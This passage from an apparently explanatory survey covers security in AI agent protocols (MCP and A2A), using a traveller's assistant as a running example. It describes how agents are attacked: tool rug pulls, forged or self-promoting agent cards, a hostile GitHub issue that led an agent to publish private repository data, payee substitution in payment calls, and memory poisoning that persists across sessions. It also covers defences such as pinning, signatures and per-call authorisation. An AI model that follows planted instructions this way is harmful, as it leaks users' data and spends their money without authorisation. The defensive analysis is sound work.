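The first change is the end of sessions. A client no longer opens a connection with a handshake, and each request carries the information the server needs to answer it. Model Context Protocol (2026), the official list of changes, adds that the list of tools may no longer vary between connections. The list may still change over time or depend on the caller's credentials, so that people see only the tools they have permission to use. This partly meets the NSA's request for role-based access. A security reviewer and an analyst may therefore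 legitimately receive different lists, and the reviewer should check the one that the analyst's agent will load. The rule against varying the list between connections does not stop rug pulls, because a malicious operator can ignore it or change the list for everyone.

The second change lets clients keep a copy of the tool list to save network traffic. The server now sets a period during which the client may treat each list as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the documentation for the official Python kit, gives a default of zero, so the list is out of date at once. The kit keeps no copy for longer than 24 hours, and discards one early if the server sends notice of a change. A stored copy may briefly delay a hostile update, but it could equally delay an honest operator's correction. When the period ends, the client fetches the new list without comparing it with the old one or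 asking anyone to approve it.

The third change tightens authorisation. MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to an account without sharing their password. The user logs in at an authorisation server, which gives the application a code to exchange for access. An attacker can trick an application that uses many authorisation servers into sending one server's code to another. The MCP maintainers consider this risk greater in MCP because one client typically connects to many servers. When a response names the server that issued it, the client must now check the name before using the code. The protocol still allows responses that omit the name, though the maintainers expect a later version to reject them. Clients must also keep the credentials issued by each authorisation server separate.

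These measures protect accounts and credentials, but they don't check whether a description is true. If the traveller's assistant verifies the hotel server perfectly, this confirms only that the hotel company's server sent the description. The company might still be dishonest, an employee might have changed the text, or an attacker might have broken into the system that publishes updates. In Microsoft's example, the outside server was the same one the manager had approved, so a stronger identity check would not have stopped the hostile description.

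In an opinion piece, *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for companies, argues that the revision moves security duties from the protocol to developers and the machines that run their software. The NSA's complaint in May suggests that developers already carried most of these duties. The Model Context Protocol roadmap published after the July release has five priority areas, including better identification of agents, but none concerns the integrity of tool descriptions, so the next specification may still leave developers to protect it. One planned feature would let a server show a few tools first and reveal others as the conversation narrows. This would save space in the context window, but a user who approves the server at the outset might not see every description that her agent will later read.

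### Fixing a description at approval

Invariant Labs recommended a direct remedy for rug pulls in its first post. The client should "pin" each tool by storing a fingerprint of what the user approved:

$$h_0 = \text{Hash}(\text{name},\ \text{description},\ \text{schema})$$

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing even one character produces a different code. Each time the harness loads the tool, it recalculates the code. If the result differs from $h_0$, the harness withholds the tool until someone has seen and approved the change. Trail of Bits recommends a similar approach, which it calls trust on first use, with an alert whenever a server adds a tool or changes a description.

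Pinning would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration and the update in Microsoft's example. It takes little computation. Because the harness compares the text exactly, no model or filter has to judge whether the text is hostile, and an attacker can't get around the check with cleverer wording. The specification does not require pinning. A server that announces changes to its tool list should notify subscribed clients, but the client doesn't have to ask the user again, and a malicious operator can omit the notice.

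Alfred and Bob (2026), in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, describe a small company's own pinning system and acknowledge its weak point: it would accept a server that was already poisoned when they first approved it. Someone therefore has to read the original description, and the poor quality of ordinary descriptions makes that harder. Hassan (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, used a model to assess 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1 per cent of the descriptions; 56 per cent failed to state the tool's purpose clearly. A reviewer used to vague, badly organised descriptions has little reason to question one more odd sentence. Some attacks also use characters that are invisible on screen, which the client would have to reveal before a person could review them.

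Automatic scanning can help at this stage, but not enough to replace reading the descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that searched descriptions for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 7.2 per cent of 125 harmless descriptions. Alfred and Bob report that their scanner caught all 20 poisoned samples and raised no false alarms on 42 real tools, but they planted the samples themselves and concede that an attack in plain language could get through.

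If the hotel company rewords its booking tool's description every week and the client asks for approval each time, the traveller will soon approve the changes without reading them. Operators have good reasons to edit descriptions. Hassan found that fuller ones raised agents' task completion rate by a median of 5.85 percentage points. A client can reduce the burden by showing only the words that changed, and by leaving the tool's previous version out of use until the traveller has time to review them. In a company, someone other than the agent's user can make the decision. Microsoft advises reviewing a changed description as carefully as a changed system prompt, at least for critical agents, because the model uses both as guidance on what to do.

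Pinning also checks tools one at a time. In the email and WhatsApp attacks, the trusted server's descriptions never changed, so an exact check on them would have passed every time. The danger came from adding a second server to the same context window. To prevent this, a client has to treat each new server as a change to the whole session, or keep the servers' descriptions apart so that the text supplied with a fact-of-the-day tool is not in the window when the agent writes a message. The fingerprint also doesn't cover a server's code or responses, so its operator can change the code or put hostile text in the responses while keeping the approved description.

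It is not settled who should build these checks. Invariant Labs wanted changes to the protocol, the servers and the clients. Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

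## Attacks through agent cards and remote agents

Somebody connected the traveller's assistant to the hotel server, but the assistant may find the flight agent by itself during the job. Before it hands over any work, it reads an agent card that the other company wrote. The card describes a remote agent much as a tool descriptor describes a tool. In the threat model, the card and everything the remote agent later sends back belong to the channel $P_t$.

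### From a card to a delegated task

An A2A agent publishes its card at a fixed address on its own domain, so any client that knows the domain can fetch it. Ghumare advises developers not to put the card behind a login, because that would stop new clients from discovering the agent. A2A does not specify how a client learns the domain. An early version of A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* describes direct configuration, in which a developer enters a known partner's details in advance. This is simple and effective, but it does not help an orchestrator find new agents. The standard also allows catalogues of agents but defines no registry, so a company that wants one has to build or buy it.

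*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts 14 fields in the current agent card format, eight of them required. Four contain free text: the agent's name, description, provider and skills. Each skill has its own name and description, and often a few sample requests. Most of the other fields are settings, such as the addresses where the agent accepts work and the kinds of login it supports.

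For the Lisbon trip, the harness might fetch the cards of three flight agents and place their free text in the context window. The model compares the cards with the task and picks one. The harness then opens a task at the address on that card and sends the dates, the remaining budget and perhaps the traveller's name as it appears in her passport. Ordinary software cannot easily check the choice, because A2A gives skills no defined meaning. Ghumare notes that matching a task to an agent is still left to a model or to rules the developer writes. The choice is therefore another action drawn from $\pi_\theta$, and part of the model's input comes from each candidate agent. The chosen agent receives the traveller's details as soon as the task opens, usually before anyone has looked at its card.

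### Forged cards, false claims and hidden instructions

An attacker can forge an agent card to impersonate another agent. In one version, which Ghumare calls shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that the work goes to the attacker. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent-building framework AG2, adds that a substituted card could drop a login requirement or advertise abilities the real agent does not have.

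A genuine card can also make false claims. The flight company may advertise that its agent can rebook cancelled flights when it cannot. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABreak* that everything in a skill entry comes from the publisher alone and that A2A provides no way to verify it. An agent could claim expertise in a sensitive field, collect the confidential data that comes with a task, and return invented results without breaking the protocol's rules.

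In other cases the card contains instructions for the model that reads it, perhaps to prefer this agent over its rivals. This is indirect prompt injection, and it can occur even when the card's publisher is genuine and its list of skills is accurate. The categories overlap when an attacker breaks into a legitimate company's website and replaces its card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider this more serious than a card on a newly registered domain, because the attacker inherits the trust the company has earned, including its place on approved lists.

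### What a signature proves

A2A lets publishers sign their cards, and version 1.0 specifies how. The publisher's software first rewrites the card in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It signs those bytes with a private key. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature $\sigma$ with the matching public key $k$:

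$$\text{Verify}_k(\text{card},\ \sigma) = 1 \ \Rightarrow\ \text{the holder of the private key signed exactly this card}$$

A valid signature shows that the card has not been altered, since changing a single character makes the check fail. It also shows who signed the card, provided the client knows whose key $k$ is. The signature block can include an address for fetching the key. A client that accepts any such address would also accept a card that an attacker had forged and signed with their own key. Lotfi and colleagues list the trust model for these keys among A2A's weaknesses. Ghumare recommends verifying the signature, then deciding separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

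Shadowing fails against a client that knows the right key and checks it. A signature doesn't protect against false claims or embedded instructions, because the company signed those along with the rest. Lotfi and colleagues propose addressing false claims by having independent bodies sign statements about particular skills, and having clients require such a statement before they delegate a sensitive task. They acknowledge that the statement would not guarantee what the agent does once it is running.

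Protection against forged agent cards is optional. In AG2, a developer has to turn on card signing and signature checking separately. Ghumare thinks client-side checking should come before any other security work, because an unverified card is "a URL a stranger chose for you".

Lotfi and colleagues analysed the A2A specification and did not attack products. They used language models to turn the specification into 929 formal statements and then into a map of the states an A2A exchange can pass through. They searched this map for attacks by a participant who follows every rule and enables every optional safeguard. They reviewed the 16 candidates manually, confirmed 11, rejected four that existing rules prevented, and discarded one duplicate. The 11 are gaps in the design, so they affect every product that follows the specification unless its developers add their own protections.

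### Wording that wins the task

A publisher may be able to get its agent chosen without putting a false claim or an instruction in the agent's card. In a study reported in October 2026, Qiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro a set of agent cards and 106 requests to book plane tickets. The set included a copy of the air-ticketing agent's card with one feature changed, and the researchers recorded which card the model chose.

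Both models preferred short names, choosing them 96.7 per cent of the time over names that were three times as long and meant the same. They preferred longer descriptions, however, and chose a card 89.6 per cent of the time when its description was simply repeated three times. They chose a description with a positive tone over a negative one about 98 per cent of the time. When two descriptions were closer in tone, they chose the more positive one 84 per cent of the time.

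The 98 per cent result is the least troubling, because avoiding an agent whose card describes it negatively is reasonable. The result for the repeated description is harder to justify. The models are old and the researchers tested only one kind of task, so the percentages may not apply to current products. But a scanner that looks for injected instructions would flag none of these cards, and a company could make the same changes while writing ordinary advertising.

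### The cards on the public internet

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for agent cards that companies had published. They requested a card from each of 36.1 million registered domains in the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public web archive, and found 310 distinct valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. This seems very few for a standard with such wide backing, but many agents may operate inside companies or appear only in private catalogues, where this method would not find them.

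Two people independently labelled each card as benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of the 310 cards, and all ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious. After discussing these, they settled on 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

The malicious card advertised an agent called Einstein. Its description claimed 94.7 per cent accuracy and unmatched features, and included a line saying that Einstein should be the top recommendation for anyone seeking cryptocurrency agents or blockchain analysis tools. The line reads much like the marketing around it and is not phrased as a command. It resembles the prompts that Microsoft found behind AI-summary buttons. The published excerpt contains no request for data or money.

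The survey found one attempt at unfair promotion and no attempt at theft among the cards it labelled malicious. This is mildly reassuring about the text of public cards in early 2026 but not about the agents behind them, because the annotators judged only what each card contained, and a dishonest agent can have a card with nothing suspicious in it.

Drawing on the survey and earlier work on prompt injection, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort card manipulation into three groups:

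- Some cards manipulate selection. They may instruct the orchestrator directly, inflate the agent's ranking as the Einstein card did, or address the automated checker and ask for a favourable verdict.
- Others misrepresent capabilities. A skill may be false or out of place, such as cryptocurrency transfers offered by a weather assistant. Several skills may also look harmless separately but give the agent excessive power together.
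- A third group evades detection by making hostile content harder for automated checks to recognise.

### Using a model to screen cards

The same study introduces SECCARD, which examines a card before the orchestrator acts on it. It checks the format, applies fixed rules for suspicious patterns, and asks a language model for a verdict. This judge has no tools and no memory, so a card that fools it can only corrupt its verdict. The fixed rules rated the Einstein card as suspicious, while the model judges recognised it as malicious.

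Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried nine models as the judge. On the 310 public cards, they counted both suspicious and malicious cards as untrusted, which made 28. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreed best with the human labels. It caught 25 of the 28, a recall of 89.3 per cent, and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign cards, or 5.0 per cent. The share of its warnings that were correct, known as precision, was

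$$\text{precision} = \frac{25}{25 + 14} \approx 64\%$$

More than a third of the warnings were therefore false, although the judge was right about 95 per cent of the benign cards. Benign cards outnumbered untrusted ones ten to one, so even a small error rate among them produced many false warnings. Precision would be lower if untrusted cards were rarer. If only one card in a hundred were untrusted and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 15 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

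The table shows results for five of the nine judges. The first three result columns come from the public cards, and the last two come from cards that the researchers altered or generated.

| Judge | Untrusted cards caught (of 28) | Benign cards flagged (of 282) | Precision | Recall, altered real cards | Recall, synthetic cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64.1% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
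| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 27.0% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 17.8% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 39.1% | 33.7% | 25.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged every untrusted card but also nearly half of the benign ones, so an orchestrator that rejected every flagged card would turn away many benign agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged almost no benign cards but missed five untrusted ones. Which model is better depends on what happens to a flagged card. A false warning does little harm if a person reviews the card the same day, but it does much more if the traveller's assistant drops the cheapest flight agent without a review.

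Since 28 untrusted cards are too few to test each kind of attack, the researchers made ten altered versions of each of 60 benign public cards, one for every type of manipulation in their list. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0 per cent of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 260 hostile cards from scratch, on which recall ranged from 25.8 per cent for Mistral Nemo to 92.3 per cent for GPT-5.5.

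Most of the gap between 97.0 and 25.8 per cent comes from the choice of judge model rather than differences between the cards. GPT-5.5 scored less than five points lower on synthetic cards than on altered ones, and Mistral Nemo scored poorly on both. Scoring was also stricter on these two sets than on the public cards, because a judge got no credit for rating a malicious card as only suspicious.

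Difficulty also varied with the type of attack. On the synthetic cards, GPT-5.5 caught every direct instruction but only 86 per cent of the attempts to manipulate rankings. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 57 per cent of the ranking attempts, and two of the small models caught 17 per cent. The one malicious card that the survey found used ranking manipulation, so the judges did best on a kind of attack that the annotators did not find in public use.

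These figures measure detection, not how many of the missed cards would have changed an orchestrator's choice. The tests also did not include an adaptive attacker, who would rewrite the hostile cards after seeing a judge's verdict.

### Attacks on a working A2A system

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tried six attacks on a running system. They built the system from the A2A project's official sample code, with agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance. Five of the attacks succeeded in every trial. The sixth, card spoofing, had an average success rate of about 82 per cent across five models.

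The spoofing test gave a model one genuine card and ten slightly altered copies, and counted the attack as successful unless the model identified the genuine one. A model that guessed at random would fail ten times in eleven, or 91 per cent of the time, so the models did only a little better than chance. Reading the text is a bad way to tell an original from a careful copy, and a signature with a known key would have identified the genuine card.

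In another attack, capability cloaking, the agent's card is accurate but omits the agent's hidden functions. Li and colleagues placed one such agent in an otherwise benign system and counted the attack as a success if the system did not detect it. The 100 per cent success rate means little by itself, because it is not clear what in the sample system could have detected the attack. The effect on ordinary tasks is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

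Two other attacks used the orchestrator as a go-between. In one, a user supplied a link to a file the user was not allowed to read, the orchestrator passed it on, and a remote agent opened the file with its own privileges. In the other, a remote agent returned a document containing hidden code meant to run in the user's browser. Li and colleagues counted the second attack as successful once the document reached the client, which does not show that a browser would have run the code. They recommend that the orchestrator reject links to internal addresses and strip active content from whatever it forwards, to protect other components as well as itself. The last two attacks tied up the system with unfinished or circular tasks.

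Li and colleagues then added NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commercial-grade filter, between the user and the system. The filter cut the file attack's success rate to between 23 and 48 per cent, probably because links to internal addresses are easy to recognise. The hidden-code attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Sample code is meant to teach developers how A2A works, so these results measure the protection that the protocol itself provides. A company that had added its own checks should do better.

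### When the chosen agent misleads

Suppose the flight agent's card has a valid signature, makes true claims and contains no instructions. The assistant has chosen a good agent, but it still has to rely on what that agent sends back.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) looks at chains in which each agent does part of a task and passes on the rest. It lists several ways for a malicious agent to corrupt the result. The agent can give a wrong answer itself or get an honest agent to give one. It can also pass a false intermediate result to the next agent, rewrite the task, or alter the record of work already done. For example, if the flight agent gives a fare-comparison agent the wrong date, the comparison agent may correctly find the cheapest flights for that date, even though the traveller cannot go then. It could catch the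 error only if it also received her original request.

*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes attacks that can occur even when all the agents are honest, in which an intermediary relaying their messages changes a request, leaves out a warning or delivers messages in a different order. Deng, Gui and Zhang note that a malicious web page can also affect agents that never read it, through the summaries and extracted data they receive from one that did. In *ACIArena*, An, Li and colleagues study attacks in which a compromised agent deliberately uses the trust between agents to spread instructions through a whole system.

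These attacks work partly because agents tend to assume that a request from another agent is authorized. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks permission for an action and asks an agent with permission to perform it. The second agent complies because developers do not generally train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. This is the confused deputy problem again, with an agent in place of the low-privileged user. A familiar name may make the problem worse, since discovery and routing systems accept an agent's displayed identity without checking it, according to *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026).

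A remote agent can also ask for more information than it needs. The flight agent needs the traveller's name and dates, and may have a good reason to ask about her budget, but not about the rest of her inbox. *ConVerse*, by Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, tests this problem with personal assistants that deal with outside services in travel, property and insurance. Of its 864 attacks, 611 target privacy. The assistant cannot book anything without sharing some information, so a rule against answering questions would make it useless.

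Qiao and colleagues ran small tests of leaks between agents, with mixed results. In a group chat, only one agent knew a secret. Prompt injection mostly failed to extract it, and in the one case where the agent revealed the secret, the others did not repeat it. In a separate A2A set-up, a root agent delegated to an agent that held a secret key. A single request for the key failed in all five trials, but repeating the request up to 15 times succeeded in three of five. The user made these requests, but a remote agent that can keep replying to the orchestrator has similar opportunities to ask again.

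Two of the gaps that Lotfi and colleagues found also arise at this stage. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier so a remote agent can remember earlier parts of a conversation, but the standard does not tie the identifier to the client that started it. Another client that learned the traveller's context identifier could open a task in her conversation, receive answers based on her history, and leave misleading text for her next request. The proposed fix is for the remote agent to record which client owns each context and reject requests from any other client.

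The other gap affects requests for credentials. When an agent far down the chain needs a login, its request travels back up to the user and appears to come from the assistant she knows. A2A does not show her which agent is asking or on whose behalf. Ghumare notes that the standard recommends sending credentials outside the chain, so that the agents in between cannot read them, and that a request for authorisation does not itself grant any. Those rules help, but the user still has to decide whether to approve the request without knowing which agent made it. Lotfi and colleagues propose attaching a signed record of the chain to each request. They reported both gaps to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes to the specification.

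### Whether a false message leads to harm

A misleading message does no damage if the next agent checks it. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents make this check. The attacker is a legitimate participant with ordinary privileges and controls only its own card and messages. The researchers wrote 975 pairs of tasks in five fields, including travel and finance. The two tasks in a pair have the same goal, agents and tools but differ in one property that the attacker controls, so any difference in the outcome probably comes from that property.

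They separate two conditions that an agent should check before it acts on a message $x$:

$$\text{Auth}(x, a) = \text{Valid}(x) \land \text{Allowed}(x, a)$$

$\text{Valid}(x)$ means that the message meets the protocol's rules on identity and format. $\text{Allowed}(x, a)$ means that its sender has the authority to bring about action $a$ in this task. For example, a payment service may report in a correctly formatted message that a batch of payments has been approved, even though the service has no authority to approve anything. A signature or a login can establish only $\text{Valid}(x)$.

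The attacks often had a success rate of 90 per cent or more at their immediate aim, such as getting the orchestrator to choose the wrong service. These successes led to harm later in the task in 7.1 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the condition tested. In some conditions, therefore, later agents stopped nearly every attack that had got past the orchestrator, perhaps by looking for evidence of the approval before releasing a payment. A benchmark that measures only the first step, as the card-spoofing test in A2ASecBench does, would rate all these systems as equally insecure.

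Liu and colleagues also built a guard that checks a message's authority whenever one agent hands important work to another. On finance tasks, it reduced the success rate of the initial attacks from 86.1 to 53.8 per cent and the study's measure of later harm from 65.5 to 31.2 per cent. However, the agents completed fewer tasks with the guard in place.

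## From misleading text to stolen data and unauthorised actions

Tests by Liu and colleagues showed that misleading the model does not always lead to harm. The agent must also be able to reach something valuable and use it in a way the principal would not have authorised. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes these conditions using two terms from conventional software security. The attacker needs a source, a way to influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025, the source was an email about a staff restructuring, and the sink was the assistant's ability to submit an employee's name and address to an outside site. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests with one user request.

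### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The travel assistant meets all three in normal use. The traveller's inbox alone meets the first two, because its messages are private and anyone who knows the address can send one.

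| Condition | What supplies it on the Lisbon trip | One way to remove it | What the traveller gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Her inbox, passport details and saved notes | Search for hotels in a separate session that has only the dates and budget | The assistant cannot look up the invitation in that session |
| Untrusted content | Reviews, room descriptions, the flight agent's messages, and emails from strangers | Let the assistant read only material she has checked | Help with comparing unfamiliar hotels |
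| A way to send data out | Web requests, booking forms, payment references, and messages to the flight agent | Cut the assistant's network access and have it draft a booking for her to submit | Automatic search and booking |

Any one of these changes would stop an attacker from using a hostile review to steal her emails. With the first change, the review still reaches the model, but the attacker can learn only her dates and budget. The last change works only if she reads the draft before submitting it, since the assistant might have copied private text into the booking form.

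The ways stolen data can leave a system are easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool able to make a web request can send out stolen text, even if it only loads an image (the route EchoLeak used) or offers a link to click. He lists 14 earlier cases in products from ChatGPT to Slack. Vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took, but a vendor can do this only for its own product. When the traveller connects tools from several suppliers, she may create a combination that none of the suppliers has tested.

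The risk therefore depends on the whole session. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a demonstration that combined a hostile calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's computer. The calendar server worked correctly. The code tool made the theft possible, and it would have been just as dangerous if it had been built into the harness. The order of events also matters. The travel assistant can safely search the inbox at the start of a session if the context window contains no text from strangers, but the same search becomes risky once the assistant has read a hostile review.

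Claude Opus 4.8 resisted nearly all the attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, so Willison's June 2025 statement that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent that met all three conditions is no longer true of every model. The trifecta is a test of whether theft is possible, but the likelihood of theft depends on the model and the attack.

### One server with all three conditions

GitHub stores code in public or private repositories, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server and planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. They asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. It read the planted instructions,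 fetched material from the private repositories, and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The published text included the names of private projects, the account owner's salary, and the owner's plans to move to South America.

Willison notes that this one server met all three conditions, because it could read strangers' issues, read private repositories and publish to a public page. Each tool worked as its developers intended, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. In the researchers' test, the leak happened because a stranger's text misdirected the agent, although the NSA attributes it to "malicious or compromised tools".

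The NSA's criticism of the broad permissions fits the case better, since the agent needed to read only one public repository. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The company recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the agent from opening a private repository after the Pacman one, although it would inconvenience a developer who needed to work across two repositories. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but a developer could get much of the benefit by giving the server a key that works for only one repository.

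GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scans block the theft of these valuable secrets, but they probably would not have caught the salary or the planned move, because neither looks like a credential.

### A program with someone else's authority

An agent can also do damage without sending any data out, for instance by deleting a file or paying the wrong account. This is the confused deputy problem, and to exploit it the attacker needs no private data, only a way to get text into the context window and a tool with enough authority.

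*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from the computing company Tymshare. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission to write there, not the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

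Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had the user's permission to write the debugging output and its own permission to write the statistics, but it could not specify which one it was using. A rule against naming the billing file would have protected only that file, and programmers would have had to extend it for each new one. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

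The travel assistant similarly has the traveller's authority to pay by card, but may take the payee's details from text that a stranger wrote. If the payment tool checks only whether the assistant may make payments, it will allow a payment even if an attacker has changed the payee. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply here. The compiler's programmers knew which part of the code wrote each file and could give that part the right capability, but a model composes a payment from everything in the context window, and the finished call contains no record of whose text supplied the payee's name. David C recommends estimating the impact of prompt injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

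### What common frameworks check

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked at whether popular frameworks for building agents prevent this by default. The study distinguishes two checks. A capability gate, which is unrelated to Hardy's capabilities, determines which tools an agent may call. Per-call authorisation determines whether a particular call is allowed, including its amount, payee and other values. For a call to tool $n$ with values $v$, the two checks are

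$$\text{Gate}: \ n \in T \qquad\qquad \text{Authorisation}: \ n \in T \ \land\ v \in V(n, p, s)$$

Here $T$ is the set of tools the agent can use, and $V(n, p, s)$ is the set of values that the policy allows for tool $n$, given the principal $p$ and the session $s$. Frameworks often also check the format of the values, but this doesn't catch an attacker's account number, which has the same format as a legitimate one.

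Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public code for LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use the payment company Stripe. All of them had capability gates, but by default none checked whether the values in a call were authorised before running it. LangChain and LlamaIndex find the tool by the name the model gives and run it with the model's values. Developers who want human approval have to add it themselves. The Stripe toolkit limits which actions an agent can take and what its access key permits. Within those limits, it passes on the amount, currency and customer that the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine the internals of Stripe's remote MCP server, which may make further checks.

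Mellafe Zuvic confirmed the finding for LangChain in a test with an imitation shop. The test replaced the model with a fixed output, which was a call to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call. A companion test on LlamaIndex gave the same result. The evidence for the Stripe toolkit comes from reading the code.

These tests show how the frameworks handle a bad call, but not how often a model would make one. For that rate, Mellafe Zuvic draws on a separate sandbox test of 27 models, in which the injected text presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action 60.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 18.9 per cent for the 15 flagship models. Individual models ranged from GPT-4o-mini, which always made the attempt, to a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never did. The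 gap between the two groups is worrying because companies have a financial reason to use cheaper models for high-volume work such as customer service. However, Mellafe Zuvic had no data on which models companies use, and inferred from price alone that the cheaper group was a "deployment tier".

Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a remedy that compares each call with an operator-written policy outside the model's reach. It blocked the payout change and 48 prepared attempts to evade the policy. In a further 40 rounds, an attacking model received the reasons for each refusal and made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which ScopeGate blocked. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the control test. An earlier prototype accepted "not a number", a special numerical value, as a payment amount because the value did not register as over the limit. Checks outside the model can therefore fail too, but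 programmers can find and fix such bugs as they would in other software.

It is debatable whether the missing checks are a flaw in the frameworks. A general-purpose library cannot determine which payout accounts belong to a shop, and Mellafe Zuvic presents the findings as opportunities for hardening, not as vulnerabilities that deserve CVE numbers. The stronger criticism is that when a developer writes no policy, the frameworks run the call by default, although they could refuse it.

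A policy of this kind also suits some tasks better than others. A shop with a single payout account can easily list it. The traveller can set a limit of 900 euros, but she cannot list the permitted hotels in advance because she wants her assistant to find one she has never heard of.

### Harm without a forbidden action

An attacker can still harm her within that limit. If a planted review leads the assistant to choose a worse hotel, she may have authorised every tool call: the search, the comparison, and the booking at an acceptable price. If the assistant only recommends the hotel and she books it herself, it makes no payment call. The trifecta does not apply because no private data leaves the session, but the attack compromises the integrity of the assistant's choice.

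Microsoft illustrates this with a fictional finance chief who asks an assistant to research cloud suppliers and commits millions to the one it recommends. Weeks earlier, the executive had clicked a button to summarise a blog post, and a hidden prompt had told the assistant to favour that supplier. Microsoft reports no real loss of this kind, but the real promotional prompts it found included several for health and financial services, where biased advice could do serious harm. Microsoft adds that an assistant told to trust a website may also give more weight to comments strangers have left there.

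Victims would find such bias hard to prove. The recommended hotel may be a reasonable choice, and the traveller could establish the review's influence only by comparing the answer with one produced without the review. She does not know which text to remove, and because the model samples its answers, she might also have to repeat the request many times. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. That may expose a weak argument, but the explanation comes from the same model, which may still have the planted text in its context window.

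### Instructions that outlast the session

In Microsoft's example, the button affected a recommendation weeks later because the assistant had saved the instruction to memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the process as a sequence of sessions. If $M_s$ is the agent's memory after session $s$ and $x_s$ is the user's request in that session, the harness loads

$$c_s = \rho(M_{s-1},\ x_s)$$

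before the agent starts work. The function $\rho$ stands for whatever method the memory system uses to select notes. If an agent reads hostile text in session 3 and saves it, the text becomes part of $M_3$, and $\rho$ may return it in session 4 or session 40.

Splitting the trip into separate sessions can therefore fail if the assistant has memory. Suppose the traveller compares hotels on Monday without connecting her inbox, and the assistant saves a note based on a hostile review. On Friday she starts a session with her inbox and the booking tool but no web pages. Neither session appears to meet all three conditions, yet the saved note brings the stranger's text into the second. *PerMIT* (2026) cites the Trojan Hippo attack, which relies on such a delay, and argues that defences limited to a single turn are not enough. A harness should treat saved notes as untrusted unless it has a reliable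 record of where they came from.

Researchers at Cisco showed that such an influence could persist across restarts in Claude Code. Their attack, MemoryTrap, began when a user asked the agent to set up a repository and approved installing a software package. Code in the package altered the agent's memory files and settings for all the user's projects. Claude Code loaded the start of its memory files into the system prompt, so the model treated the attacker's text as authoritative. When the researchers asked where to keep a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it directly in the project's source code and gave no warning.

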